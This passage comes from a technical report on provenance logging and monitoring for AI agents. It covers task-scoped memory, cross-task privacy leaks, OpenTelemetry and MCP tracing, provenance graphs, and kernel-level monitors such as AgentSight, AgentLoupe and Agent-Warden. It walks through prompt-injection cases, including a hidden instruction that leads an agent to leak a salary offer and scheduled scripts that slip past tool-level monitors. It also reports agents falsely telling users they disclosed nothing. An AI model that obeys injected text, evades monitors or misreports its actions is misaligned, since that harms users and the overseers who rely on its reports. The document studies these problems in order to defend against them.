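The rule also has a consequence for summaries. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of tasks that may use two notes. If the software condenses both notes into one, and the summary may reveal the contents of either, then only tasks in

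$$S_1 \cap S_2$$

may use it. Anything larger would widen the scope of at least one note. If the salary note is for task C only and the laptop note is for task B only, the intersection is empty, and the software should keep them apart. Memory systems condense notes all the time to save space. Ding and colleagues observe that this is usually where provenance gets lost, because many entries with known sources become one summary with none.

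Research has mostly focused on storing and finding memories. Only 72 of the 435 works deal with authority, meaning who or what permits a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offer a way to roll back the effects of a bad entry.

### A memory with four scopes

Strict separation has a price here too, because agents can learn useful things from one another's work. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built a memory called MIXUA for several users who share several agents. Each entry belongs to one of four scopes: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. The design requires that

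$$\mathrm{Aud}(e) \subseteq \mathcal{G}(e) \cap \mathcal{D}(e)$$

where $\mathrm{Aud}(e)$ is the set of user-agent pairs that may read entry $e$, $\mathcal{G}(e)$ is the set for which the lesson is valid, and $\mathcal{D}(e)$ is the set that can see it without exposing private information about its original user. A fix for a bug in a public software library can go to everyone. A user's preferred document format is harmless, but it is of no use to other users.

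After each round of work, MIXUA splits the record of each task into a protected part and a reusable part and gives them to two separate writers. Every entry from the protected part stays with its user, so privacy doesn't depend on a language model marking its own entries as private. Each entry also records the situation it applies to and the tasks, users, agents and outcomes it came from.

In tests with five users and seven agents, a planted private fact appeared in the wrong scope in at most 0.02% of the privacy checks. Sharing also helped the agents. Over the later rounds, the best version raised their pass rate by 16 points compared with no memory, while a memory private to each pair of user and agent raised it by only 4. However, the protection depends on the initial split, and personal preferences leaked more often than private facts. Depending on the version, one user's preference appeared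 in another user's memory in about 1% to 5% of the checks.

The four scopes are also too coarse for the running example. All three tasks belong to one user and one agent, so even MIXUA's narrowest scope would let the agent read the salary note while working on the laptop comparison. An agent with several tasks needs its access limited by task as well.

### When harmless entries add up

Scoping every entry correctly is not enough to determine what the agent may reveal, because two entries can disclose more together than either does alone. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. The agent can infer that the user is going to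 counseling only by combining the three sessions, and it might then mention the counseling in a packing list.

The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 invented cases of this kind. In each one, the agent has to do an ordinary task that does not require the sensitive fact. With six memory systems, the agent stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it had the full text of all earlier sessions, and never when it had no history. The rates with memory systems were lower partly because some of the systems had lost or failed to retrieve one of the necessary pieces.

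Yang and colleagues then tested whether the pieces or the connections between them mattered more. They replaced names and codes that appeared in several entries with unrelated labels, and looked only at 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% in one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% in another. A filter that inspects entries one by one would have missed the role of these connections, because it would have found the same sensitive values before and after the change.

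The software therefore has to consider which entries it puts in the same context. Yang and colleagues tried the strictest limit, retrieving one entry at a time. This stopped all disclosure in the two systems they examined most closely, but in one of them the share of completed tasks fell from 20.1% to 13.2%. A less drastic option is to log every entry retrieved for each model call and the task it came from. This doesn't prevent disclosure by itself, but it lets an investigator see that a packing list drew on a medical booking. It also lets the software ask the user before combining entries from unrelated tasks.

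### Secrets that follow the agent into its next task

Telling an agent not to reveal private information is less reliable than keeping that information out of its next task. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned a private fact about the user during a task on one website and then did another task on a second website. The user had told them not to disclose personal details, and the second task did not require it. Across six models and 7,630 sessions, the agents still revealed the fact through their actions in 61.1% of cases.

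Awareness of the instruction didn't help much. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes, before visiting the second website, that it would not share what it had learned. It still revealed the fact in 56.7% of those sessions. The agent wrote down the private fact itself in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, compared with 25.5% when the task could be done without it. Once the fact was in the notes, the leak rate was about the same in both groups, 81.3% and 84.8%. This suggests that writing the fact down accounts for much of the risk, although the agent may be more likely to write down facts that it would have acted on anyway.

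Shahriar and colleagues also ran the second task alone, which is roughly what a fresh context would provide. The agents chose an option that revealed nothing in 87.2% of these sessions, compared with 31.2% when they had done the first task beforehand. When agents did both tasks, they did them in one continuous session with the full history in context, so the study measures what agents carry from task to task, not what they retrieve from long-term memory. The researchers recommend carrying over only what the next task needs rather than clearing everything, which would break tasks that legitimately build on earlier ones.

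These leaks are also hard to trace because they are a form of control influence, which a tracker that looks only for copied content could miss. The agent's own account is not reliable either. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, its final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

### What a memory entry has to carry

Ding and colleagues describe a stored item as a record with eight fields:

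$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

Here $v$ is the content, $\tau$ the time, $a$ the authority behind the item, $c$ its scope, $m$ the rules for whether and how it may change, $p$ its provenance, $r$ a link to the decisions it has influenced, and $k$ its kind, such as evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. For an agent with several tasks, a practical minimum is five fields besides the content, shown here for the note about the salary offer.

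| Field | Entry for the salary note | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The agent, in a particular model call | Finding everything else that the same call produced |
| Task | C: draft a reply to a job candidate | Finding the goal and permissions that applied |
| Sources | The salary offer | Tracing the content past the note |
| Permitted scope | This user, task C only | Keeping the note out of the laptop comparison |
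| Expiry | When the candidate accepts or declines | Ending its use when the reason for keeping it ends |

Each note needs separate fields for its writer and its sources. Otherwise, a note based on a document would look like the agent's own work, as would an unlabeled summary from a sub-agent. If the software cannot determine which of several documents a note came from, it should list them all. Some of those links will be false, but an investigator can check them later, whereas a missing source may be impossible to recover.

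The software should fill in these fields itself wherever it can, because it can access which task is running and what is in the context, and because a model that has just read a hidden instruction is unreliable at deciding who should see the resulting note. The fields also have to stay with the entry in storage, as labels do in MemLineage and in NeuroTaint, which tracks influence that leaves no copied text.

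Some entries should expire when something happens, not on a set date. The salary note stops being useful when the candidate decides, and a permission should end when the user withdraws it. When an entry expires, the software also has to find the summaries and other notes that contain its content, which it can do only if each of them lists the entry as a source.

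## Recording each tool call with its task, instruction and inputs

A tool call needs a record much like the one for a memory entry, with the task it ran under, the texts that could have influenced it and the component that wrote each field. Many agent developers already use distributed tracing to debug slow or failing software. Tracing captures much of what a provenance log needs, but standard traces omit the task, what caused the call and, by default, its contents.

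### Traces and spans

Opening one page of a large website can set off work in dozens of programs on different machines, each with its own log. To connect the logs, the first program gives the request a random trace identifier and passes it along with every call to another program. Each program logs its share of the work as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, the trace identifier, and the identifier of the span that called it (its parent). The spans of one trace form a tree. Google described this model in a 2010 report on Dapper, its internal tracing system, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting trace data, uses it today.

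Programs pass the identifiers along in a standard format called W3C Trace Context. One value, `traceparent`, holds the trace identifier and the caller's span identifier. A companion format, baggage, carries any other named values the application sends, such as a user's identifier.

In an agent's trace, the outermost span usually covers the whole run, and the model calls and tool executions have spans inside it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes an early problem with MCP, where the agent and the server produced two unconnected traces. The MCP specification now reserves places in a request's metadata for `traceparent` and baggage. The MCP client, on the agent's side, writes these values into each outgoing tool call,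 and the server reads them so that its spans join the client's trace. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, works this way. StudioMeyer's *mcp-otel*, a package that does the same, dates the rule to the MCP release candidate of 28 July 2026 and adds that anything relaying the request has to pass the values on unchanged.

A trace describes work and includes data only as an attribute of that work. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, represents both work and data as nodes in a graph. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for it. In the running example, the salary offer is an entity, opening it is an activity, and the user and the AI agent are both agents in PROV's sense. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can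 derive from another. A span corresponds to an activity, so a developer who wants to turn a trace into a provenance graph has to add nodes for the data.

### What OpenTelemetry records about an agent

OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the fields of a span, which let one company's software read another's traces. A working group began writing conventions for generative AI in April 2024, and version 1.39 added MCP. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 moved the generative AI conventions, including those for MCP, to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and listed the conventions as "Development", so the names can still change. The table shows the fields that matter most for provenance, as they stood before the move.

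| Field | What it holds | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | The session or thread | When available |
| Response identifier | One output of the model | Recommended |
| Tool call identifier | One tool call | Recommended if available |
| Tool name | For example, the email tool | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | What the agent sent and received | Only if the developer opts in |
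| Input messages | The chat history that the model received | Only if the developer opts in |

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of standard fields, has identifiers for the agent, the conversation, the response, the tool call and the data source, but not for the task. It also has a workflow name, but a name such as "customer_support_pipeline" describes a type of process, which may run thousands of times. OpenTelemetry's fields for MCP include a session identifier but no task identifier. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a third-party extension, lists tasks among the gaps in the standard and adds fields for them. It defines a task as a unit of work by an individual agent, which is close to the meaning here but doesn't include a goal or permissions.

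Conversation and trace identifiers are poor substitutes for a task identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* treats a conversation as a session or thread, and the three tasks of the running example share one session. Monitoring products such as Honeycomb, which requires a conversation identifier and groups spans by it, would therefore put all 16 tool calls in one group. Trace identifiers don't match tasks either. A single trace may contain all three tasks if the user asks for them in one message, and the laptop comparison will probably have a second trace if the agent resumes it next week.

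A proposal for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, has the same gap. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* uses baggage to pass along two identifiers, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent. These help a tool server decide whether to allow a call or how many calls to accept. But in the running example, one agent does everything for one user, so the payment, the report, the draft and the leaked email would all carry the same two identifiers.

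Developers can close the gap by adding a task identifier to every span and to the baggage. The software around the model should set this identifier, as with the fields of a memory entry. A random string is better than a descriptive name, since baggage may be sent to outside tool servers and a descriptive name could reveal private details, such as a job offer.

OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often sensitive and large. With the default settings, the trace of the leaked email would show that the email tool ran, when it ran and whether it failed, but not the recipient or the body. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping this content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. This suits provenance well, because an investigator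 can see the structure of a run without reading sensitive content such as salaries.

If a developer turns on the recording of input messages, an investigator can reconstruct which tool results the model received at each step, because each result in the chat history carries the identifier of the call that produced it. This works only if the software hasn't shortened the messages to save space. Tracing systems commonly keep only a sample of traces, but they have to record every call that can have a side effect, since one missing span can break a chain of causes.

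### Why a parent link doesn't show influence

A parent link shows that one piece of work happened inside another, but agent traces don't use these links consistently. In the Kubernetes proposal's examples, a tool call is the child of the model call that requested it. In Greptime's example traces, model calls and tool executions are both children of the agent's run, and only their order suggests which model call requested which tool.

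One of Kube Agentic Networking's examples traces an agent's attempt to email a social security number and a credit card number. A gateway, a program that checks calls on their way to the tool server, blocks the email. The trace runs from the model call to the tool call, then to the gateway, its privacy check and the rule that blocked the email. This fully explains why the email was blocked, but no span shows where the agent got the two numbers, which an investigator would want to know next.

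A trace of the running example would be just as uninformative. In Greptime's layout, all 16 tool calls have the same parent, with no links between them. In the Kubernetes layout, the email is the child of a model call, but that call had 12 texts in its context. Sorting the spans by time adds little, because every read comes before every action.

### A graph with nine relations

A provenance graph needs edges with more specific meanings than "inside" or "after". In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide the nodes into evidence units and execution units, much as PROV does. An evidence unit has content that someone can compare with other content, and an execution unit is an event with an actor and a time. A typical log entry for a tool call mixes the two, so the graph records the call and its output as separate nodes joined by an edge.

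The nine relations fall into four families according to the evidence that establishes them. The examples come from the three tasks, with a few invented details.

| Family | Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use | A step had something as an input | The model call behind the email had all 12 texts in its context |
| | Generate | A step produced something | The same call produced the email's address and body |
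| | Update | A new version followed an old one | The agent revises the draft reply |
| Content | Derive | Content is a transformation of earlier content | The email's body comes from the salary offer |
| Causal | Trigger | Something made a step happen | Page 4 led the agent to send the email |
| | Depend-on | Something shaped a step's arguments or behaviour | The choice of recipient depended on page 4 |
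| Semantic | Support | Evidence justifies a claim or action | An invoice justifies the amount of the payment |
| | Contradict | Two contents conflict | Two reviews give different battery lives |
| | Invalidate | Something makes a stored record unusable | The supplier announces new bank details |

Software can log the procedural relations as they happen, although Update needs a memory store that keeps versions. Derive requires judging whether one text is a transformation of another. Establishing a causal relation usually requires a rerun without the suspected cause. A rerun is unnecessary if the surrounding software started the step in response to an event, such as a scheduled reminder, because it can log that event as the trigger. The semantic relations depend on what the two texts say, regardless of what the agent did with them. Invalidate also depends on who had the authority to replace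 the record, and when.

Content flow corresponds to Derive, and control influence corresponds to the two causal relations. The semantic family adds justification. The leaked email has a complete set of causes but no support, because nothing the user asked for justifies sending it. The bank balance may well support the payment by showing that the company could afford it, but the agent never used the balance. A graph with only one type of edge would confuse an investigator in both cases.

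Wang and colleagues deliberately left out "happened before" as a relation. The timestamps on the nodes already give the order, and readers could mistake an edge for dependence. In the running example, four model calls each used 12 texts and generated an action. The resulting 48 links come from the procedural family alone. They correctly record what was available, but it would be wrong to read them as causes.

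### Drawing edges from a log

Some edges narrower than "it was in the context" are available without any judgment by a model. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, build a graph from an agent's log with four rules:

1. If one step writes to a named piece of stored state and a later step reads it, join the write to the read.
2. If a tool returns an identifier, such as a note's or a transaction's, and a later call uses the same identifier, join the two. The match must be exact and must appear in a field where the software lists the call's sources.
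3. If the model requests several tool calls in one message, join each of them to that message.
4. Join each tool call to its result.

They keep the links between consecutive steps as well, and then measure how far an injected instruction is from a sensitive action such as sending an email. The sequence distance $D_T$ counts steps in the order they happened. The influence distance $D_I$ is the shortest path once the four rules have added their shortcuts, so that

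$$G = D_T - D_I \geq 0$$

measures how much closer the two are than the log suggests. In one run of 26 events, the injection came 16 steps before the email, but a path of only five links connected them. An agent can produce such a shortcut by saving a note early in a run and opening it again just before it acts.

Hossain and Haldar recorded 360 long runs by four models and found 454 pairs of an injection and a sensitive action. The influence distance was shorter in 440 of them, with a median gap of 9. Their fourth rule is the most generous, because a call and its result are arguably one event. Without that rule, 413 pairs still had a gap, but the median fell to 3. In a set of banking tasks, where runs were much shorter and agents didn't save notes for later, only 78 of 231 pairs had a gap.

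These numbers show that the number of intervening steps is a bad measure of safety, but not that the new distance measures influence. Hossain and Haldar call the paths candidate pathways, and they found no significant association between the size of the gap and attack success ($p = 0.088$). They also tried blocking any sensitive action within a given distance of untrusted text. With a limit of two links, using the influence distance caught five attacks that the sequence distance missed and stopped no additional harmless actions. With a limit of eight, it caught 48 more attacks but also stopped 15 more harmless actions, out of only 73 in the test.

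This graph is also hard to use for attribution because it links consecutive steps. Every event therefore has a path to every later one, and only the path's length is informative. Without those links, the four rules would miss both causes of the leaked email. The salary file existed before the session, so the log contains no write to match its read, and the address on page 4 is ordinary text rather than an identifier issued by a tool. The rules work better for the supplier's payment if its arguments include an invoice number that an earlier call returned. They take little computation and are worth applying to every log, but they find only influence that the software itself tracks, for example through file writes or identifiers, and it usually doesn't track the influence of an attacker's text.

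### Marking how each edge is known

A graph may contain a logged read next to a guess, and a reader has to be able to tell them apart. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, defines an agent's run as

$$G = (V, E_X, E_D, \tau, t, \sigma)$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes, and $\tau$ and $t$ give their types and times. $E_X$ contains the execution edges, such as one agent handing work to another, which a program can read straight from the trace. $E_D$ contains the dependency edges, which say what each step relied on. The function $\sigma$ gives every dependency edge one of three grades. An edge is "observed" if the ordinary trace shows the access, for example when a coding agent edits a named file. It is "declared" if developers had to add logging to capture the access, and "inferred" if it rests on a stated assumption. The weakest such assumption is that each step used every earlier step.

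Wang and colleagues use "declared" and "inferred" differently. For them, a declared edge is one that the agent itself reported, and an inferred edge is one that a person or model assigned afterwards. They would call an edge from Zhao's added logging "instrumented", like any other edge that the software records. A provenance log should therefore name the method behind each edge (software log, text comparison, rerun, or the agent's own statement) and not rely on a one-word grade.

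Even an observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same thing. In one of the datasets Zhao uses, a change to a database gets an edge from every earlier database read, since the trace doesn't show which read mattered. The same cautious rule produced 48 links in the running example.

Zhao then tested whether dependency edges help predict which runs fail. The baseline was a simple model that uses only the size of a run, such as its number of steps and tool calls. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guesswork. On SWE-Gym, a set of coding runs, adding four summaries of the dependency edges raised the score from 0.663 to 0.804. But the score was 0.811 with altered edges, where a program changed which earlier steps each step depended on but kept the number of dependencies the same. Over all six datasets, the real and altered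 edges predicted failure about equally well.

Where an edge points still matters. Two of the four summaries depend only on how many dependencies each step has, so the rewiring could not change them, and predicting failure is different from explaining an action. A counterfeit graph of the running example might have the right number of edges but link the email to the bank balance and a laptop review, which would make it useless to an investigator. The result does show that a graph can look informative and improve a prediction even when its edges are wrong. A clear case is a graph that assumes each step used every earlier one. A run of $n$ steps then has $n(n-1)/2$ dependency edges, so counting them reveals only the length of the run.

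### A complete record of the email

No published convention covers everything an investigator would need to know about the leaked email. The record below combines OpenTelemetry's identifiers with a task, a list of the context and separate fields for causes.

| Field | Entry for the email | Who writes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Session, trace and span | One identifier for each | Agent software, before the call |
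| Active task | B: compare laptops | Agent software, before the call |
| Authority | The user, and the message that asked for the comparison | Agent software, before the call |
| Model call | The response that requested the email | Agent software, before the call |
| Context | References to the user's requests and the 12 texts, each with its origin and the task that read it | Agent software, before the call |
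| Tool call | The email tool, a call identifier, attempt 1 | Agent software, before the call |
| Arguments | The outside address and a reference to the stored body | Agent software, before the call |
| Permission | Allowed, with the name of the deciding rule | Gateway, before the call |
| Result | Accepted for delivery, with the time and message identifier | Tool server, after the call |
| Side effect | One email to an outside address, not reversible | Gateway, after the call |
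| Instruction | Page 4, with the method that established it | Investigator or analysis program, later |
| Data | Body from the salary offer (task C), address from page 4, with the method for each | Investigator or analysis program, later |
| Tasks served | None | Investigator, later |

The software should save the first part of the record before it releases the call. If it waited for the result and crashed before saving anything, the log would have no trace of an email that had already been sent. If the log has an entry without a result, an investigator can at least see that the call may have gone through.

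The context field is the one most often missing from ordinary logs, and everything in the last three rows depends on it. It can take little space if the software stores each text once and refers to it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Kube Agentic Networking also suggests using hashes for prompts. The four actions then need 48 references but only 12 stored texts. The hash also lets an investigator check that a stored text is the one the model received, which matters for a web page that may have changed since.

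The instruction and the data sources belong in separate fields from the context because the software can't know them when the call runs. At that moment, the honest entry is that any of the 12 texts may have caused the email. Later findings should go in as additions, with their date and method, and leave the original entries untouched. That way, a mistaken conclusion about page 4 does no lasting damage to the record. (Someone also has to protect the log from tampering, since whoever can rewrite it can hide the leak.)

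The record has one field for the task that was active during the call and another for the task the call served. The agent software tracks which task is active, so it can fill in the first field with B. Filling in the second requires a judgment about the user's request, in this case whether the email served B.

### Parallel calls, retries, callbacks and shared calls

Real runs are more complicated than one call followed by one result. Few published conventions cover tasks in the more complicated cases, so most of the rules here follow from the definitions above.

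When a model requests several calls in one response, each call gets its own identifier and all of them carry the identifier of the response. They also share a context, so the result of one cannot have led the model to request another. For example, if one response requested both page 4 and the salary file, the hidden instruction on page 4 cannot have led the agent to open the file, because the page was not yet in the context. Someone reading a log sorted by time could wrongly conclude that it did if page 4 were listed first. The calls can still affect one another outside the model, for example if two of them edit the same document, so the log needs the start and end time of each.

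A retry can be a second attempt at the same call or a new call. If the payment service doesn't answer, the software may send exactly the same request again without consulting the model. This second attempt keeps the call identifier and gets a new attempt number. If the software instead shows the model an error message and the model tries something else, the new request is a new call, with a new context and a link to the failed one. The context should include the error message, since a tool server wrote it and it could contain an instruction. Kube Agentic Networking recommends a common trace identifier for retries, and notes that an agent often changes the arguments or even the tool. But a trace usually contains other calls too, so the direct link is still necessary. After a timeout, the software should record the first attempt's result as "unknown", not "failed", because the payment may have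 gone through.

Some results arrive long after the call. The bank may confirm the supplier's payment an hour after the request, when the agent has moved on to task B, the laptops. If the software used the active task, it would file the confirmation under B. Instead, it stores the call identifier and task when it sends the request, and the confirmation must include that identifier. This applies MPI's rule for background threads to a network. If a callback arrives without a known identifier, the software should record its task as "unknown" until someone can determine it.

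A confirmation can influence only the model calls made after it enters a context, so the log must also record when it was added. If the confirmation starts a new step by itself, the cause is clear and the software can record a Trigger edge immediately. It can give the new step its own span with a link back to the payment, instead of holding the first span open for an hour.

One call can serve two tasks. The agent might open the company's purchasing rules once and use them for both the payment and the laptop comparison. The log should record this as one call with two task identifiers. Two entries would be harmless for a read, but if the shared call were a payment, the company would appear to have paid twice. A span has only one parent, so the second task has to go in a list of tasks or in a link, which OpenTelemetry allows between any two spans.

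Shared calls with side effects need more caution, because the agent could use one task's permissions to do something for another. If a single payment covers the supplier's invoice and a new laptop, task A's permission to make payments doesn't cover the laptop, because the user asked only for a comparison in task B. The record should state which task authorises each part of the call. If the agent software can't separate the parts, it should make the agent issue two calls.

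## Following an agent's effects into the operating system

The leaked email appears in the log because the agent sent it with an email tool. Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes, and the log records the command but not everything the command did. Suppose the hidden instruction on page 4 had told the agent to save a small script that opens the salary offer and sends it to the outside address, and to schedule the script for an hour later. The tool log would show shell activity during task B but no email. The agent might have finished all three tasks and exited before the offer left the computer.

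*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent running the model GLM-4.7-Flash on 111 programming tasks and found that shell commands took 98.8% of the time it spent on tools.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor misses if it checks only tool calls. They had a model write 114 runs in which a coding agent broke a project rule, such as a requirement to run the tests before saving a change. The agent broke the rule directly in some runs, through a script in others, and in the rest through a harmless-looking command that hid the forbidden step inside another program. Three methods that check tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations and dealt with almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane, which checks inside the kernel, detected 77.2%. The researchers chose the mix of runs, so these figures don't show how often real agents break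 rules this way.

### Small programs inside the kernel

All system calls go to the kernel, so a monitor placed there can record what a command does. On Linux, recent monitors do this with eBPF, a way of loading small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that a program will finish and access only memory it is allowed to use. The program then runs whenever execution reaches a chosen point, called a hook. *eBPF Documentation* lists system calls, network events and the start and end of functions among the available hooks.

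A hook can also be placed in a software library. An agent encrypts its traffic with the model provider, but a hook in the encryption library can copy each message just before encryption or just after decryption. This gives the monitor the prompts and responses without any change to the agent.

A simpler monitor takes regular snapshots of the running processes, and it can miss short ones. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested such a monitor on processes that lasted about 16 ms. It caught 18 of 30 with a snapshot every 20 ms, and none with a snapshot every 500 ms. An eBPF program runs at every event, so it doesn't miss short processes this way, but it can still lose records if they arrive faster than the analysis software reads them. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitored shell for agents that pauses the command when the buffer of unread records is 75% full.

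### AgentSight: matching model responses to system events

AgentSight records an agent's model traffic and the system events of the agent and all its descendant processes. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine three clues to decide which response led to which event:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event comes within a window of 100 to 500 ms after the response.
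- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a coding agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack.

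This method would miss the scheduled script. The system's scheduler starts it, so it doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside the time window. AgentSight would record the agent saving and scheduling the script, but not the script sending the salary offer.

If concurrent tasks A and B run the same command within half a second, none of the three clues can separate the two processes, because both descend from the agent, fall within the window and have matching arguments. AgentSight monitored six sub-agents working on one software project and found that they were delaying one another by locking files, but it didn't measure how often the links between responses and events were correct.

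Wong and Chen warn against joining records by time when work overlaps. In artificial event streams with several matching processes, choosing the one nearest in time produced false links. Their system, ExecWeave, draws a link only if exactly one process matches. This is safer, but it can still link the wrong process if the monitor missed the true one and an unrelated process happens to match.

### AgentLoupe: a label that travels

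AgentLoupe doesn't have to match the two streams afterwards, because it labels activity as it happens. When a thread sends a new prompt to a model, AgentLoupe recognises the prompt by keywords and gives the thread and its encrypted connection a number, the chain identifier. The number then spreads in these ways:

- A new process or thread inherits it from its parent.
- A labelled process passes it to any file it writes. The label belongs to the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, and not to its name.
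- A process that later opens or executes the file takes the label from it.
- A labelled process passes it to a socket (one end of a connection) when it connects or sends data, and a process that receives the data takes it from there.

The scheduled script would therefore remain traceable to the agent. The script file carries the label of the chain in which the agent wrote it. The process that runs the script an hour later takes that label, and so does the connection that sends the salary offer.

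Bao and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which an agent schedules an hourly job that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries covering five exchanges with the model and traced the attacker's connection back to the request that had led to the job. In their other case study, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project guidelines file. A later session loaded the file and ran a hidden command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

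These cases show that labels can survive a delay or a change of session, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many false links AgentLoupe creates or how many true ones it misses. False links seem likely for programs that open many files. For example, a backup program that opened one labelled file among a thousand would take on its label and pass it to the whole archive. Users can reduce false links by making labels expire or by excluding certain items.

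The researchers also timed three jobs by Claude Code, a coding agent, and averaged five runs of each.

| Job | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

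Spreading the labels causes most of AgentLoupe's overhead, and nearly all of it during compilation, which makes many system calls and few model calls.

### Starting a new chain at each prompt

If labels only ever spread, they would soon connect everything an agent had touched, recreating the dependence explosion. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new chain at each independent prompt. Suppose a session opens a guidelines file that carries label 5, and the user then makes a request. AgentLoupe gives the request label 9 and records a link from 9 to 5. Files written for this request carry only label 9. An investigator who suspects the guidelines can follow the link, but the new files aren't marked as part of the old chain.

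Two other rules limit how labels spread. An older label cannot replace a newer one, and labels from one session cannot enter another. AgentLoupe still records each transfer it blocks, so evidence of possible influence remains.

All five exchanges in the first case study belong to one chain, so a chain evidently continues while the agent works on a request. Like a user turn, a chain will probably merge tasks requested together and split a task that takes several user messages, so an investigator would still need task identifiers.

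### Agent-Warden: four rules for processes and files

Agent-Warden, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, leaves the model traffic alone and tracks only processes and ordinary files. Each has a marker that is 1 if it has a connection to the agent and 0 if it has none. The markers spread by four rules:

1. A process started by a marked process is marked, and it stays marked if it loads a different program.
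2. A file is marked when a marked process writes to it.
3. An unmarked process is marked when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent is marked.

Cui and colleagues express the rules in one formula. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be a row of markers, one for every process and file, at time $t$. Let $C^{(t)}$ be a table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if the event at time $t$ can carry influence from $i$ to $j$, and zeros elsewhere. Then

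$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Take the agent, a script, a file and an unrelated program, in that order. The row begins as (1, 0, 0, 0). It becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) when the agent starts the script, (1, 1, 1, 0) when the script writes the file, and (1, 1, 1, 1) when the unrelated program reads it. No event in the formula can turn a 1 back into a 0.

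Agent-Warden counts a read or write only if it succeeded and moved some data. This is stricter than AgentLoupe, which passes on a label when a process merely opens a file.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an independent monitoring program then read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in 30 out of 30 runs, with each of its two methods of storing markers and on each of two computers. It also detected a read that happened tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. The researchers designed the scenario to exercise the four rules, so the test confirms that the software follows them, but not that the rules give accurate results in everyday use.

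Agent-Warden caused a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% on a synthetic workload of 1,000 rounds of starting processes and handling files. This is less than AgentLoupe's overhead, but the two were tested on different workloads and Agent-Warden records less. It has no rule for network connections, so in the salary example its graph would reach the process that ran the script but would not show that process sending anything. It also misses files that a program reads and writes through memory mapping, which treats a file as part of the program's memory.

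Delayed effects can also outlast the markers. Agent-Warden keeps its markers in memory, and they disappear when the computer restarts or the kernel discards its record of a file to free up space. A job scheduled for next month could therefore lose its markers before it runs. FLOWSH avoids this by storing its labels on disk in each file's metadata.

### When tasks share a process or a thread

Agent-Warden's marker doesn't identify a task. If each task has its own process, an investigator can still tell the tasks apart in the graph, because it shows which process started each one and what each one read and wrote. But all threads of a process share one marker, so if tasks A, B and C run as threads of a single agent process, their reads and writes merge at one node.

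The fourth rule can also connect tasks that use separate commands. Suppose the agent process runs a command for task A, then one for task B and one for task C. When A's command ends, Agent-Warden draws an edge from it to the agent process, which then starts B's command. The graph now has a path from A's command to B's, and it gains paths from A's to C's and from B's to C's in the same way, even if no command used another's output. The rule exists because a short-lived process often does work for its parent, and Cui and colleagues accept that it can create false links.

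AgentLoupe labels threads, so it should be able to separate tasks that run on different threads. But many agents are asynchronous programs, which switch between tasks on a single thread whenever one has to wait. Coroot's *Instrumenting the Node.js event loop with eBPF* explains that programs written for Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, work this way. Claude Code, the agent in AgentLoupe's tests, ran on Node.js when Zheng and colleagues measured it for AgentCgroup.

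Suppose tasks A and B have separate contexts but share a thread. Bao and colleagues do not report testing this case, so the following is an inference from AgentLoupe's design.

| What happens | Label on the thread |
|---|---|
| A sends a prompt | 1 |
| While A waits, B sends a prompt | 2 |
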